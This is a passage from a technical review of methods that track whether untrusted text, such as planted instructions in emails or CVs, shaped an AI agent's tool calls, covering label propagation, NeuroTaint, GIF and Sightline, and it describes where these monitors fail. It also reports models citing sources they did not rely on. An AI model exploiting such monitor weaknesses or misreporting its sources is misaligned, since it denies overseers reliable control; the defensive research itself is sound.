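An operator who has just learned that a record is bad needs only the first row. The log lists the writes that received the record, as in Airlock, and re-scoring 200 of them takes 400 passes. Building the whole provenance graph in advance takes much more computation, because nobody knows yet which read will turn out to be wrong.

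Re-scoring requires the probabilities a model assigns to an existing text. Many hosted models don't provide these, and probabilities for newly generated tokens are no substitute. Liaw and colleagues' method also needs gradients, which only someone running the model can compute. The remaining options are to run the writer model again without the read, or to score the text with an open proxy model, whose scores may not match the writer model's.

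### What a retrieval log can determine

If the harness didn't store its contexts, or the provider has retired the model, nobody can repeat the write. The operator may still have a retrieval log that lists which memories the agent retrieved for each task and whether the agent succeeded. Behnam (2026) works out in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* what such a log can show about each memory's value, meaning its average contribution to success.

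Most agents retrieve a fixed number of memories each time. Suppose an agent always retrieves two and succeeds half the time, whichever two they are. It might succeed 10% of the time without memories, with each memory adding 20 percentage points, or it might succeed 50% of the time without them, with the memories adding nothing. The log would look the same in both cases, and more tasks wouldn't separate them because every task would also have two memories. Behnam proves that with a fixed retrieval size, no log of any length can determine the value of a single memory, even if the memories interact.

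Varying the number of memories per task can fix this. With four memories, six tasks that cover every pair leave all four values undetermined. Adding one task with a single memory and one with three determines all four values if the effects are additive.

It is also impossible to separate the effects of memories that the agent always retrieves together. Suppose the log contains tasks of different sizes, and the notes on Corvin's delivery time and Corvin's prices always appear together. If success is 30 points higher when the agent has both, we can conclude only that they add 30 points in total. The delivery note could account for all of the increase or none of it. Standard regression software will return a value for each note anyway. Ridge regression, for example, would assign about 15 points to each, an even split that could be mistaken for a finding but comes entirely from the method.

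Behnam checked 14 memory benchmarks in 55 configurations, and none determined the value of any memory. The proposed remedy, LEDGER, merges memories with identical retrieval histories and values them as one unit. It also varies the retrieval size and fills about 40% of each retrieval with the relevant memories that the agent has retrieved least often.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several passages, retrieving the top 3, 5 or 8 memories from a fixed ranking determined only 0.1% of the values, because each smaller set was contained in the larger ones. LEDGER's retrieval rule raised this to 79.7% but lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the rule raised accuracy by 2.7 points, probably because ordinary retrieval found only 24% of the useful memories there, compared with 93% on HotpotQA.

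### Randomising what the agent reads

LEDGER chooses memories by how often the agent has retrieved them, so its estimates still rely on a model of how their effects combine. Randomised retrieval instead chooses them by chance, as a clinical trial assigns treatments. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) uses it for memories that the retriever never returns. These made up 54% of the memories needed to answer the questions in LongMemEval, another benchmark of long conversations, and 67% in LoCoMo. The value estimated from a log is close to zero for such memories, just as it is for useless ones.

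The method reserves some of the six places in the context for memories drawn at random from a pool. With 90 tasks, two reserved places and a pool of 32, each memory gets a reserved place five or six times. The estimate of a memory's effect is the average result with the memory minus the average result without it. Because the reserved places are filled at random, no memory is systematically paired with easier or harder tasks.

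The estimates are noisy, however. If the agent succeeds about half the time, six appearances give a standard error of about 21 percentage points. On LongMemEval, the AUC for separating required memories from others was 0.66, compared with 0.54 when Behnam and Wang randomly removed memories from the store instead. Removing a memory from the store often had no effect, because the agent retrieved the same context in 52% of cases. They also included the required memories in the pool, but when they tried three practical rules for choosing the pool, almost none of those memories were selected.

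Random additions can't separate the effects of two notes that always rank at the top, because the agent already retrieves both every time. The harness would have to leave notes out at random too. If it withheld each note independently 10% of the time, about 810 of 1,000 retrievals would contain both notes, 90 only the first, 90 only the second, and 10 neither. Comparing these groups would separate the two effects. If the notes are duplicates, the agent would do equally well in the first three groups, and only the 10 retrievals with neither note could show that it needed one of them. Withholding notes more often would improve the evidence, but it would also make the agent's answers worse.

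Behnam and Wang added a place that forces a memory out. This raised the AUC by only 0.007, and when they used the estimates to choose which memories to delete, the number of required memories lost rose from 6 to 10.

Even a well-randomised log estimates only an average, which is little help in explaining a particular write. On LoCoMo, Behnam and Wang's estimates had an AUC of 0.78 when calculated for the question at hand, but 0.58 when pooled over many questions. None of the ways they tried to combine estimates from past questions had a correlation above 0.10 with how much a memory contributed to new ones. A stored copy of an email's context is far more useful than a thousand logged retrievals for finding out whether the note about Corvin caused that one email to Adler.

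## Permissive label propagation, NeuroTaint and Sightline: tracking untrusted text through a model

An operator with stored contexts can trace a faulty record once the damage is done. To prevent the damage, the harness has to know before a payment goes out whether untrusted text shaped it. By default, information-flow control assumes that everything in the context did, so the write inherits the most restrictive label. If $\ell(c)$ is the label of read $c$ and $C$ is the context, the label of the write is

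$$L = \bigsqcup_{c \in C} \ell(c),$$

where $\sqcup$ combines labels into the least restrictive one that covers them all. If the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", one untrusted read makes the write untrusted. Airlock applies the same rule to faults.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* builds this rule into a system called FIDES. Its basic planner keeps one running label for the conversation and combines it with the label of each new message. The running label can become more restrictive but never less, so after the bakery agent reads one email from a stranger, every later tool call in that conversation counts as untrusted.

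Memory spreads the label further. Suppose 10% of the bakery's stored records are untrusted and the agent writes each new note from four records picked at random. A new note is trusted only if all four records are, so the probability is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. If the agent then writes each later note from four of these notes, about 19% are trusted, and in the generation after that about 0.1% are. A policy against paying anyone on the basis of untrusted data then blocks almost every payment. This is the label explosion mentioned earlier, which researchers also call label creep.

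How many of these labels are wrong depends on the program. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) examined 353 pairs, each a value a program inserts into a prompt and a sensitive operation the program later performs. The value affected the operation in 110 pairs, so labelling all 353 would have a precision of 0.31.

### Dropping labels that the write doesn't need

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, keep only the labels of reads that the write needed. They pick a less restrictive label $L'$, remove every read that $L'$ doesn't cover, and check how well the model still predicts the original write $y$. They measure this by perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the text more likely:

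$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x, C) = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{|y|} p(y_i \mid x, C, y_{<i})\Big)^{-1/|y|}.$$

Here $x$ is the request. The removed reads count as unnecessary if

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x, C_{|L'}) - \text{PPL}(y \mid x, C) \le \lambda,$$

where $C_{|L'}$ is the reduced context and $\lambda$ is a tolerance that the operator sets.

In the earlier removal example, the Friday promise had 8 tokens and a log-probability of −6.0, which is a perplexity of 2.12. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5. If the message about yeast is the only untrusted read, removing it lowers the perplexity to 2.09, so the promise can be labelled trusted. If the note about Corvin is the only untrusted read, removing it raises the perplexity to 3.49, so the promise stays untrusted.

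The test handles duplicates well because it removes all untrusted reads together. Two untrusted notes with the same delivery time are both removed, so neither can hide the other's effect. If a trusted note also gives that time, the promise is rightly treated as trusted, since it has independent support.

With two labels, the test takes one extra scoring pass. With a separate label for each read, 14 reads have 16,384 combinations. Siddiqui and colleagues search downward from the full context and abandon a branch once removing reads makes the write too much less likely. This finds every smallest sufficient set if adding a document never makes the write less likely. The yeast message breaks that assumption, so in practice the search can miss some sets.

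The test has two implementations. The prompt-based version puts the documents in the prompt and re-scores the write for each reduced context. The other version keeps the documents out of the prompt and uses a kNN language model, which predicts the next token once from the model alone and once from retrieved passages that resemble the text so far, then mixes the two predictions. Removing a document changes only the prediction from retrieved passages, so the whole search needs one additional model call.

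Their baseline was introspection, which means asking the model which documents it used. They tested all three methods on questions about invented people, with 14 documents in each context. The first two methods had 64 questions, and introspection had 63 because its prompt used one as a worked example. A result counted as correct only if the method found every smallest set of documents that could answer the question, and no other sets.

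| Method | Exactly right, Llama-2 7B | Exactly right, Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based test | 86% | 86% |
| kNN language model | 53% | 58% |
| Introspection | 2% | 13% |

The 86% figure includes an extra pruning step based on Shapley values, without which it was 81%. It also depends heavily on choosing a good tolerance. Newer models would probably do better at introspection, because it improved with model size. The result of the prompt-based test is less likely to change with newer models, since it was the same for both sizes.

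The results were worse on news articles, where each reliable article had an unreliable counterpart on the same subject. The 7B model correctly improved 57% of the labels that could be improved, but 23% of its improvements dropped a label that the answer needed. With a realistic retriever, these figures were 50% and 30%. The third test used 40 handmade conversations with an agent. Siddiqui and colleagues report a more permissive label in over 85% of cases, presumably counting only the 20 conversations in which an improvement was possible.

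An error rate of 23% would be unacceptable for a security check that only relabelled the write. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this problem by running the model again on the reduced context and returning the new write instead of the old one. The model can't use text it never received, so the new write contains nothing from the removed reads, even if the test was wrong or an attacker manipulated the test. The guarantee assumes the original labels are correct. An untrusted read can still affect whether the harness returns the old write or the new one.

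In the earlier example, the untrusted note determines only the date in a long email. Removing the note barely changes the perplexity, so the test may wrongly drop the label. The second run then produces an email without the note's delivery time, in which the agent might ask the mill for the time or guess it. The email may be worse, but it doesn't rely on the note, so a high tolerance reduces quality rather than security.

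This only works before the write takes effect. If the agent has already sent the email, an operator can still use the perplexity test to look for dependence, but without the guarantee.

### NeuroTaint: auditing a finished run

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which analyzes the logs of finished runs. A policy file lists the tools that can bring in untrusted text, such as web search, and the tools that can do harm, such as sending email. NeuroTaint builds a provenance graph from the log and stores labels with each memory the agent saves, so the labels come back when the agent fetches that memory days later.

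This gives NeuroTaint the candidate parents of each risky tool call. It then checks them in order of increasing cost:

1. It searches the call for a unique marker that it added to the untrusted text when the text arrived.
2. It looks for shared wording.
3. It compares embeddings of the two texts.
4. It repeats the embedding comparison on small chunks of the source, so that one relevant paragraph doesn't get lost in a long page.
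5. If nothing matches, it asks a judge model whether the agent would still have made the call with neutral text in place of the read.

Only the last check could link the note about Corvin to the order placed with S-114. But the judge only predicts what would happen without the read, and nobody re-runs the agent to check. NeuroTaint also replaces one read at a time, so, like leave-one-out, it can miss a read's influence when the read has duplicates.

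Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a test set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted text is supposed to reach or influence a risky call. The agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini, and a scenario counted as flagged if the detector raised an alarm in at least three of five runs. NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, compared with 0.505 and 0.540 for FIDES.

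| Type of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint correct | FIDES correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text or markers | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Fragments of a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Reworded text, including across sessions | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Influence only on the agent's choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| No flow, ordinary controls | 180 | 179 | 86 |
| No flow, but both texts share a subject | 14 | 0 | 5 |
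| No flow, but the model could know the content already | 6 | 5 | 3 |

FIDES is a strange baseline here, because a detector that flagged every scenario would beat it overall, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The version that Cai and colleagues tested looks for a known path from an untrusted tool to a risky one. It raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses, and it missed 25 of the 30 flows between sessions or agents. A conservative rule that carried labels through memory should have caught those flows, so the recall gap doesn't show that conservative labelling misses flows.

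NeuroTaint misclassified all 14 shared-subject scenarios, which are the ones that matter most for a relevance gate. They make up only 7% of the no-flow scenarios, but an agent's retriever picks documents because they share a subject with the task. If all 200 no-flow scenarios had shared a subject and NeuroTaint had flagged them all, its precision would have been 0.48.

The thresholds may also be a problem. Cai and colleagues normally require an embedding similarity of 0.60, or 0.85 for retrieved memories, but raise it to 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If those policies apply to the no-flow scenarios, the detector's settings depended on the right answer, and precision would probably be lower in practice.

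The paper cites an ablation as evidence that the judge model is necessary, but it reports only recall by scenario type, with every component switched on. These results don't show how much recall would fall without the judge, or how many of the 37 flows that affected only the agent's choice would have been found by the text comparisons anyway.

The benchmark's labels also describe what should happen in a scenario, so a flow counts even if the agent ignored the untrusted text. When Cai and colleagues ran the agents on claude-opus-4-6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. They attribute this to the stronger model refusing to act on planted text. That is plausible, but recall doesn't distinguish flows NeuroTaint missed from flows that never happened.

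They then asked a second model whether each flagged action was unsafe. When claude-opus-4-6 was the reviewer, it dismissed all 16 false alarms and only 8 of the 187 correct flags. This could reduce an operator's workload when the concern is an attack, but it would help less with ordinary mistakes, because an email that promises flour on the wrong day doesn't look unsafe.

### GIF: measuring flow in bits

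The conservative rule and NeuroTaint both give a yes or no for each read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests softer labels that record how much information an output carries about each labelled input. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures something close to this for models whose internals the operator can access.

GIF considers what would happen if someone added a little random noise to the embeddings of one read's tokens, and how much the model's next token would reveal about that noise. This quantity is the mutual information $I(U;Y)$ between the noise $U$ and the next token $Y$. It is too expensive to compute exactly for a large model, so GIF uses an approximation:

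$$\text{GIF} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(I + \tau M).$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\tau$ is the variance of the noise, and the matrix $M$ describes how strongly small changes to the read affect the probabilities of the next token. In an example with a hiring agent, an instruction planted in an applicant's CV contributed 82 bits to the agent's recommendation, while the employer's criteria contributed 27 bits.

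Štorek and colleagues prove, with a machine-checked proof, that

$$I(U;Y) \le \text{GIF} + o(\tau),$$

where $o(\tau)$ is an error that shrinks faster than $\tau$ as the noise gets smaller. So for very small changes to a read, GIF doesn't underestimate the flow. The guarantee is only local, however. Correcting Corvin's delivery time from 3 days to 13 is a large change, and the proof doesn't cover it.

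They report near-perfect recall on three security benchmarks. GIF can also narrow what a judge model has to examine. With GIF, the small model Qwen3 8B matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 as a judge at less than 1/81 of the cost.

### Sightline: attention with a calibrated miss rate

When a model is confident, its output can depend heavily on an input even if small changes to that input have little effect. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model chooses between two tokens and is almost certain of one. The measured sensitivity to the input is about $4 \times 10^{-8}$, but reversing the input flips the choice. This is a practical problem because Qwen3-8B leaves less than 1% of the probability to other tokens in about one in five outputs. A short tool call, such as an order to S-114, could easily be one of them.

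Sightline therefore uses attention, which doesn't vanish when the model is confident. Xu and colleagues prove that in a standard transformer, a small change to a read can affect the output only through attention to it. But a head can attend strongly to text that has no effect, and a read that gets little attention can still determine the output. So Sightline learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate that a read was used.

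It runs the model once over the recorded prompt and output. For a read that occupies the token positions $S$, and a position $t$ from which the model predicts an output token, the attention from head $h$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$m_t^{\ell h}(S) = \sum_{i \in S} a_{ti}^{\ell h},$$

where $a_{ti}^{\ell h}$ is the attention weight on token $i$. For each head, Sightline records the average of $m$ over the output, its highest value, and the read's share of the head's attention to the prompt. For Qwen3-8B this gives 3,456 numbers per read. A logistic regression turns them into one score.

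Keeping the heads separate is important. When Xu and colleagues averaged the heads within each layer, Macro-F1 (a score out of 100 that weights used and unused reads equally) fell by 6.6 to 13.7 points. MemLineage's untested attention rule adds up all layers and heads, so it would also discard the differences between heads.

The second step is calibration, which sets the cut-off so that Sightline misses at most a chosen share $\alpha$ of true flows. Xu and colleagues take labelled calls from $n$ families of code repositories, where a family is a repository and its copies. They draw one true flow at random from each family, sort the scores, and use the $k$th lowest as the cut-off, where

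$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor.$$

With 999 families and $\alpha = 0.01$, the cut-off is the 10th lowest score. If a new family resembles the old ones, the true flow drawn from it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. The chance that it falls below the cut-off is therefore at most 10 in 1,000. This bound holds for any scoring method, but a better method removes more false edges at the same miss rate.

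They tested this on calls from 2,103 repository families that Sightline hadn't seen in training. With every method calibrated to miss about 1% of true flows, they measured how many false edges each one removed from a graph that counted every input as used:

| Model | Sightline | Best rival | Removing one read at a time | GIF (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6% | 29.4% | 14.1% | 3.4% |
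| Granite 4.2 3B | 58.5% | 22.4% | 18.9% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 61.6% | 37.7% | 18.3% | 1.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 43.9% | 26.8% | 13.2% | 12.1% |

When they calibrated on a different collection of repositories, Sightline still removed 43.8% to 60.1%. The scan took at most 0.2 seconds per call.

Sightline also handled duplicates better than removing one read at a time did. Xu and colleagues added two more copies of a value to the prompt and checked whether each method ranked the original above an unrelated passage. Removal had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.69, not far above guessing, while Sightline's was at least 0.99. This is useful to an operator looking for every copy of an error, but it also means Sightline can report a read whose removal would change nothing.

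The 1% refers to flows as judged by three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which read each prompt and output and settled disagreements by majority vote. They counted a read as used if the output reflected its content or if the content determined a decision. That definition covers the choice of S-114, but a judge that sees only the text could still miss it. The judges also didn't re-run the model, and another model had invented the inputs based on the surrounding code.

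One part of the study did measure changes in the output. Xu and colleagues took 906 reads behind Qwen3-8B's most confident outputs, replaced or removed each one, and ran the model again. In 84 cases, the output changed with one replacement value but not with another. Sightline found 80% of these, while removing the read found 46%. This supports using attention, but a 20% miss rate is much higher than the calibrated 1%. However, the 84 cases were deliberately difficult, and the 80% may come from a different cut-off.

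The miss rate can also be higher in some cases than on average. When calibrated to miss 5% of flows overall, Sightline missed 10.1% where Qwen3-8B was most confident. Calibrating separately for each confidence level fixes this but removes fewer false edges.

In a separate test on an agent under attack, Sightline removed half the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of flows. A policy that blocked risky calls with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 attack calls. But the attacks came from an existing benchmark and were not designed to evade Sightline. An attack designed to do that would break the assumption that new calls resemble the calibration data.

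### Reads that the evidence can't settle

Each of these systems needs a default for a read that might or might not have influenced the write:

| System | Default | Effect if the default is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative rule, as in FIDES | Keep the label | Someone blocks or checks a sound write |
| Permissive propagation | Drop the read if the write stays likely enough without it, then write again | The new write is worse, but has no content from the read |
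| NeuroTaint | Report no flow | An affected write goes unnoticed |
| GIF | Report the number of bits and let a separate policy decide | Depends on the policy |
| Sightline | Keep the read unless its score is below the cut-off | Usually a false edge |

NeuroTaint's default has the same weakness as MemLineage's trusted default, but NeuroTaint keeps the read in its graph, so an operator could later check the read by removing it.

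Sightline's default is safer and misses only 1% of the inputs that matter, but these make up a larger share of the inputs it drops, because about 87% of the inputs in Xu and colleagues' data reached the output. Out of 1,000 inputs to Qwen3-8B, Sightline would drop about 9 of the 870 that mattered and 85 of the 130 that didn't, so roughly one dropped input in eleven mattered. By the rule from the Airlock discussion, dropping these inputs is worthwhile only if missing an affected write is less than about eleven times as bad as having to check one. Precision would rise modestly, from 0.87 to about 0.95, because most edges were already correct.

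An agent that retrieves many memories and uses few of them could gain much more. If one read in ten mattered and the error rates stayed the same, only about one dropped read in 590 would have mattered. But they would probably change, because an agent's memories differ from the inputs in a prompt template. The bakery would have to calibrate on its own logs, with labelled flows from at least 99 independent sessions. With fewer, $k$ is zero at a miss rate of 1%, and Sightline keeps every read.

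## Premise recovery and memory use: relevant reads on which the write does not rest

A read and a write can concern the same subject without the write depending on the read. NeuroTaint wrongly reported a dependence in all 14 of its test scenarios where the two texts shared a subject but no information flowed between them. Suppose the bakery agent also has a note that Corvin raised its prices in May. The note and the Friday promise are both about flour from Corvin, but changing the price would not change the promise. Retrieval tends to fill an agent's context with such reads.

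### Finding what a decision rests on

Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026), in *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, tested how well language models distinguish decisions that depend on an earlier one from decisions that only share its subject. Many software teams record each important design choice, with its context and consequences, in an architecture decision record (ADR). A team that reverses a decision has to find its blast radius, the later decisions that depended on it. The paper calls one decision a premise of a later one if reversing the first would force a review of the second. A "see also" link or a remark about the project's history doesn't qualify. This criterion resembles replacing a read rather than deleting it, but it is looser than influence because the team may review the later decision and keep it.

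Architecture decision record (ADR) 9 for Content Publisher, a British government publishing tool, calls for saving each edition and revision of a document in the application's own database. This presupposes ADR 2, which gave the application a local datastore that syncs with a central service. A premise is stated if the later record refers to it by number, title or content. ADR 9 never refers to ADR 2, so the premise is implicit.

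The researchers collected 1,060 ADRs from 36 code repositories and picked 60 as targets. They paired each target with up to 40 of the nearest earlier records in its repository, which gave 1,529 pairs. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, labelled the pairs independently. They agreed on 61 premises, of which 42 were stated and 16 implicit (they disagreed about the type of the other 3). Treating every paired record as a premise would therefore have a precision of only 0.04.

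The tested models received the same targets with the ADR numbers masked. Some prompts gave only the candidates' titles, while others added up to 300 characters of each decision. Some models reasoned before answering. The table shows averages over three runs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| System | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall, implicit premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
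| Word overlap | – | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Embedding similarity | – | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | Titles | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Decision text, reasoning | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Decision text | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Decision text, reasoning | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Gemma4-26B | Decision text, reasoning | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
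| GLM-5.3 | Decision text, reasoning | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The two similarity methods each found 2 of the 16 implicit premises, while the larger models found most of them. Each implicit premise changes recall by 0.06. Reasoning helped Qwen3.8-27B find more of them, but it also made the model name more candidates. When Sandulu and colleagues let word overlap name as many candidates, its recall of implicit premises rose by 69% as much as Qwen3.8-27B's had with reasoning, so much of the benefit may come from naming more candidates.

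### Mistaking a shared topic for a premise

Over three runs with decision text but no reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B predicted 227 premises, of which 72 (32%) were wrong. With both decision text and reasoning, 26% of GLM-5.3's predictions and 22% of Gemma4-26B's were wrong. Reasoning probably doesn't explain these lower rates, because Gemma4-26B's rate was about the same without it (21%) and Qwen3.8-27B's was higher with it (38%).

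One of the researchers classified Qwen3.8-27B's 72 errors without knowing which pairs the model had got wrong. In 52 of them, the two records only shared a topic. Without those 52 errors, the model's precision would have been 0.89 instead of 0.68. The 72 errors involved 46 distinct pairs, three of which looked like real premises that the annotators had missed. Nobody classified most of the errors by GLM-5.3 and Gemma4-26B, so shared topics could account for a different proportion of those errors.

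Qwen3.8-27B was rarely wrong about any given pair. Each run had about 24 false positives among some 1,440 pairs without a premise, a rate of 1.7%. But there were only 61 premises to find, so those false positives made up a third of its edges. The rate must be higher for pairs that share a topic, but nobody counted those pairs.

More candidates make the problem worse, as they do for line matching on long web pages. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (Chen and Wang, 2026) studies gates that decide whether an assistant should bring up a stored memory. A similarity threshold set to give false alarms 5% of the time with 8 memories gave them 84% to 100% of the time with 2,048. Judge models started with a lower false-alarm rate, but it also rose as memories were added. If the scores are independent, keeping the rate at 5% with 2,048 memories means wrongly accepting a given memory only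 about once in 40,000 comparisons. These gates choose which memories to recall rather than which edges to keep, but a gate that checks many reads against each write has the same difficulty.

A written reference to an earlier decision also does not reliably show that the later decision rests on it. Sandulu and colleagues used a rule to collect links where one ADR mentions an earlier one or claims to depend on it. Of 60 such links on which the annotators agreed, only 34 (57%) were premises. Using the links as ground truth would also have changed the study's conclusion by making word matching look nearly as good as asking a model. Against the links, Qwen3.8-27B's F1 falls from 0.76 to 0.56, while that of word overlap rises from 0.47 to 0.53.

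Both annotators for the main labels are Claude models, so they may share a bias, and their close agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.859, where 1 is perfect) can't rule that out. A person checked whether 32 of the premises were stated or implicit and agreed with the labels on 30, but didn't check whether they were premises at all. The implicit labels are the least certain. When the researchers removed one worked example from the instructions and repeated the labelling, 4 of the 16 implicit premises disappeared and none of the stated ones did.

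### Decisions left standing after a reversal

The corpus contains 66 superseded ADRs. Links in the text led to one later decision that was still in force although its premise was gone. For 30 of the 66, the two Claude models also searched 254 candidate pairs for dependents without such links. Both models found a record whose storage keys used a format that the team had since replaced, and one model flagged another record. The total is 2 or 3 stale decisions, far below the threshold of 20 that Sandulu and colleagues had set in advance. More may exist, because the models' search skipped the other 36 superseded ADRs and any dependents written after the replacement decision.

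If stale decisions are really this rare, a tool that looks for them would have a precision well below 0.68. At a false-positive rate of 1.7%, it would wrongly flag about four of the 254 pairs and correctly flag one or two true dependents.

### Following a memory into an action

No log records what an engineer had read before writing an ADR. An agent's log can show what was in its context and what it did next, and Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, use such logs in a system called MemUse. A judge model examines each delivered memory and rates three things separately:

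- **Relevance.** The memory must apply to the task. Sharing a topic, file or function isn't enough, so a memory about another bug has to contain a mechanism or procedure that also applies to this one.
- **Influence.** The agent may have acted on the memory, used a preview to open the full text, merely mentioned it, or done none of these.
- **Consequence.** If the agent acted on the memory, the action may have helped, done harm or made no difference.

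The judge also rates whether the memory was accurate and whether it was new to the agent.

Each memory has a credit window, which is the range of steps whose actions the judge can attribute to it. The window opens at the first step with the memory in context. It usually closes when a later delivery of the same memory replaces the earlier one, and otherwise at the end of the run. If the agent sees a preview and later opens the full text, actions from then on count towards the full text. The window stays open when the harness removes the memory from the context, because the agent can still follow advice it has already read. The judge follows an action's consequences even after the window closes, since a later test may show whether a change worked.

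Long windows were necessary because 52% of the memories that agents acted on first shaped an action at a later step than the one that delivered them, and 11% did so at least five steps later. A graph that connected each memory only to the next write would miss about half of these uses.

The judge reads the rest of the context at delivery and the agent's earlier steps to rule out information the agent already had. The memory gets credit only for details that appeared in neither. In the example given to the judge, a memory delivered at step 6 states that fetch() needs a delay between retries, and the agent adds one at step 7. If the agent had already planned the delay at step 4, the memory gets no credit. If the agent had only asked whether a delay was needed, the memory's influence is undetermined. If the agent had only printed the code, it counts as having acted on the memory.

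This can go wrong in both directions. An agent that had only printed the code might have noticed the missing delay without help, and an agent with a plan might have forgotten it without the reminder. We can't tell from the log what would have happened in either case.

### How often delivered memories went unused

Xu and colleagues applied MemUse to 8,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. MemGovern supplied the agents with cards distilled from GitHub discussions, Mem0 with memories extracted from earlier tasks, and TencentDB Agent Memory with working principles and learned procedures.

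| Memory system | Memories judged | Relevant | Relevant ones unused | Acted on | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGovern | 21,270 | 1,247 | 51% | 112 | 10 |
| Mem0 (two configurations) | 93,624 | 1,142 | 78% | 281 | 4 |
| TencentDB | 57,300 | 4,118 | 75% | 321 | 2 |

"Unused" means that the judge found no sign that the agent had acted on the memory, opened it in full or mentioned it.

The agents acted on 714 of the 172,194 memories, or 0.4%. A gate that kept only the 6,507 relevant ones would raise precision from 0.004 to at most 0.11, so about nine in ten edges would still be false. Precision would be at most 0.29 even if influence also included opening a memory, mentioning it, and every undetermined case. This gate would use a stricter standard of relevance than a shared subject. It would also lose some edges that matter, because 5 of the 16 harmful memories were irrelevant and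 the agent followed them anyway.

TencentDB's block of general working principles is an extreme case of relevant memory going unused. The judge rated it relevant in all 1,996 runs where agents received it, but they acted on it in only 9. Prior knowledge only partly explains why relevant memories went unused. About half of the unused relevant memories in MemGovern and Mem0 were new to the agent, as were 90% of those in TencentDB.

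All these figures come from one judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and nobody has compared its ratings with a person's. The judge also saw the correct solution to each task, which may have affected its relevance ratings. The bigger problem is that a rating of no influence means only that the judge found no evidence of it. A block of working principles could make an agent more careful throughout a run without producing any action traceable to it. The true share of influential memories is therefore probably higher than 0.4%, but only re-running the agents without the memories could show by how much.

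### Evidence of dependence and its cost

When a write contains a detail that the agent could have got from only one read, that detail is strong evidence that the read shaped the write, and it is easy to obtain. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) planted facts such as an agreed refund in one session and gave the agent a task that required them in a later one. An automatic check confirmed that the value appeared nowhere else in the later session. Agents without memory never completed these tasks, so when the right amount appeared in a tool call, it almost certainly came from memory.

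In some tasks, the fact had changed since the agent first stored it. The retriever returned the current value in 55 of these cases, and the agent acted on it in 30. In some of the other 25, the old value was also in context and the agent used that. The two memories then have exactly the same subject. For example, one note might give Corvin's delivery time as 3 days and another as 13 days. Only the value in the write shows which memory the agent used.

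The experiment's 23,440 sessions cost $42.57 in total. But matching values misses some uses. A person checked 100 sessions and found that the automatic match had missed a use in seven of them, typically because the agent had reformatted the value. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 quoted a remembered refund, declined to pay it and asked for a supervisor's approval. The memory shaped that response, but matching could not detect it because no payment contained the amount.

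Asking the writer model for its sources takes even less compute, but the model may cite a passage just because it shares a phrase with the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguished citations that support a statement from citations that the model relied on, and found that the model hadn't relied on up to 57% of its citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words of a model's answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, then ran the model again. On one set of questions, the citation moved to that passage for 14% of claims, although the original source was still in the context. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker but switched its citation to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

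Khan and Bhuyan also show why such tests need a control. When they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, the new answer cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time. The rate was 100% without the planted words, so the high rate with them is not evidence that they caused the citations.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, checked models' accounts of which information they had used by removing a piece of information and re-running the question four times. They scored each model by the average of its accuracy on information that had changed the answer and on information that hadn't, so guessing gives 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Training Qwen3-8B on the results of removal tests raised its score from 0.49 to 0.86. But the trained models still sometimes credited information that agreed with their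 answer when they didn't need it to reach that answer. This error accounted for 48 of the 50 false attributions that annotators examined.

A judge might make fewer topic errors if asked, for each candidate, whether reversing it would force a review. Sandulu and colleagues suggest this question but haven't tested it. With about 25 candidates per decision, it could take 25 calls instead of one. MemUse's more thorough examination took 77,329 calls and 31.5 hours for 15,271 sets of memories, or about five calls and 150,000 input tokens per set. Some of that reading may be unnecessary. The software sent back 949 answers, mostly because the judge hadn't read all the required evidence, but the judge changed a rating in only 17 of the 809 that Xu and colleagues could compare.

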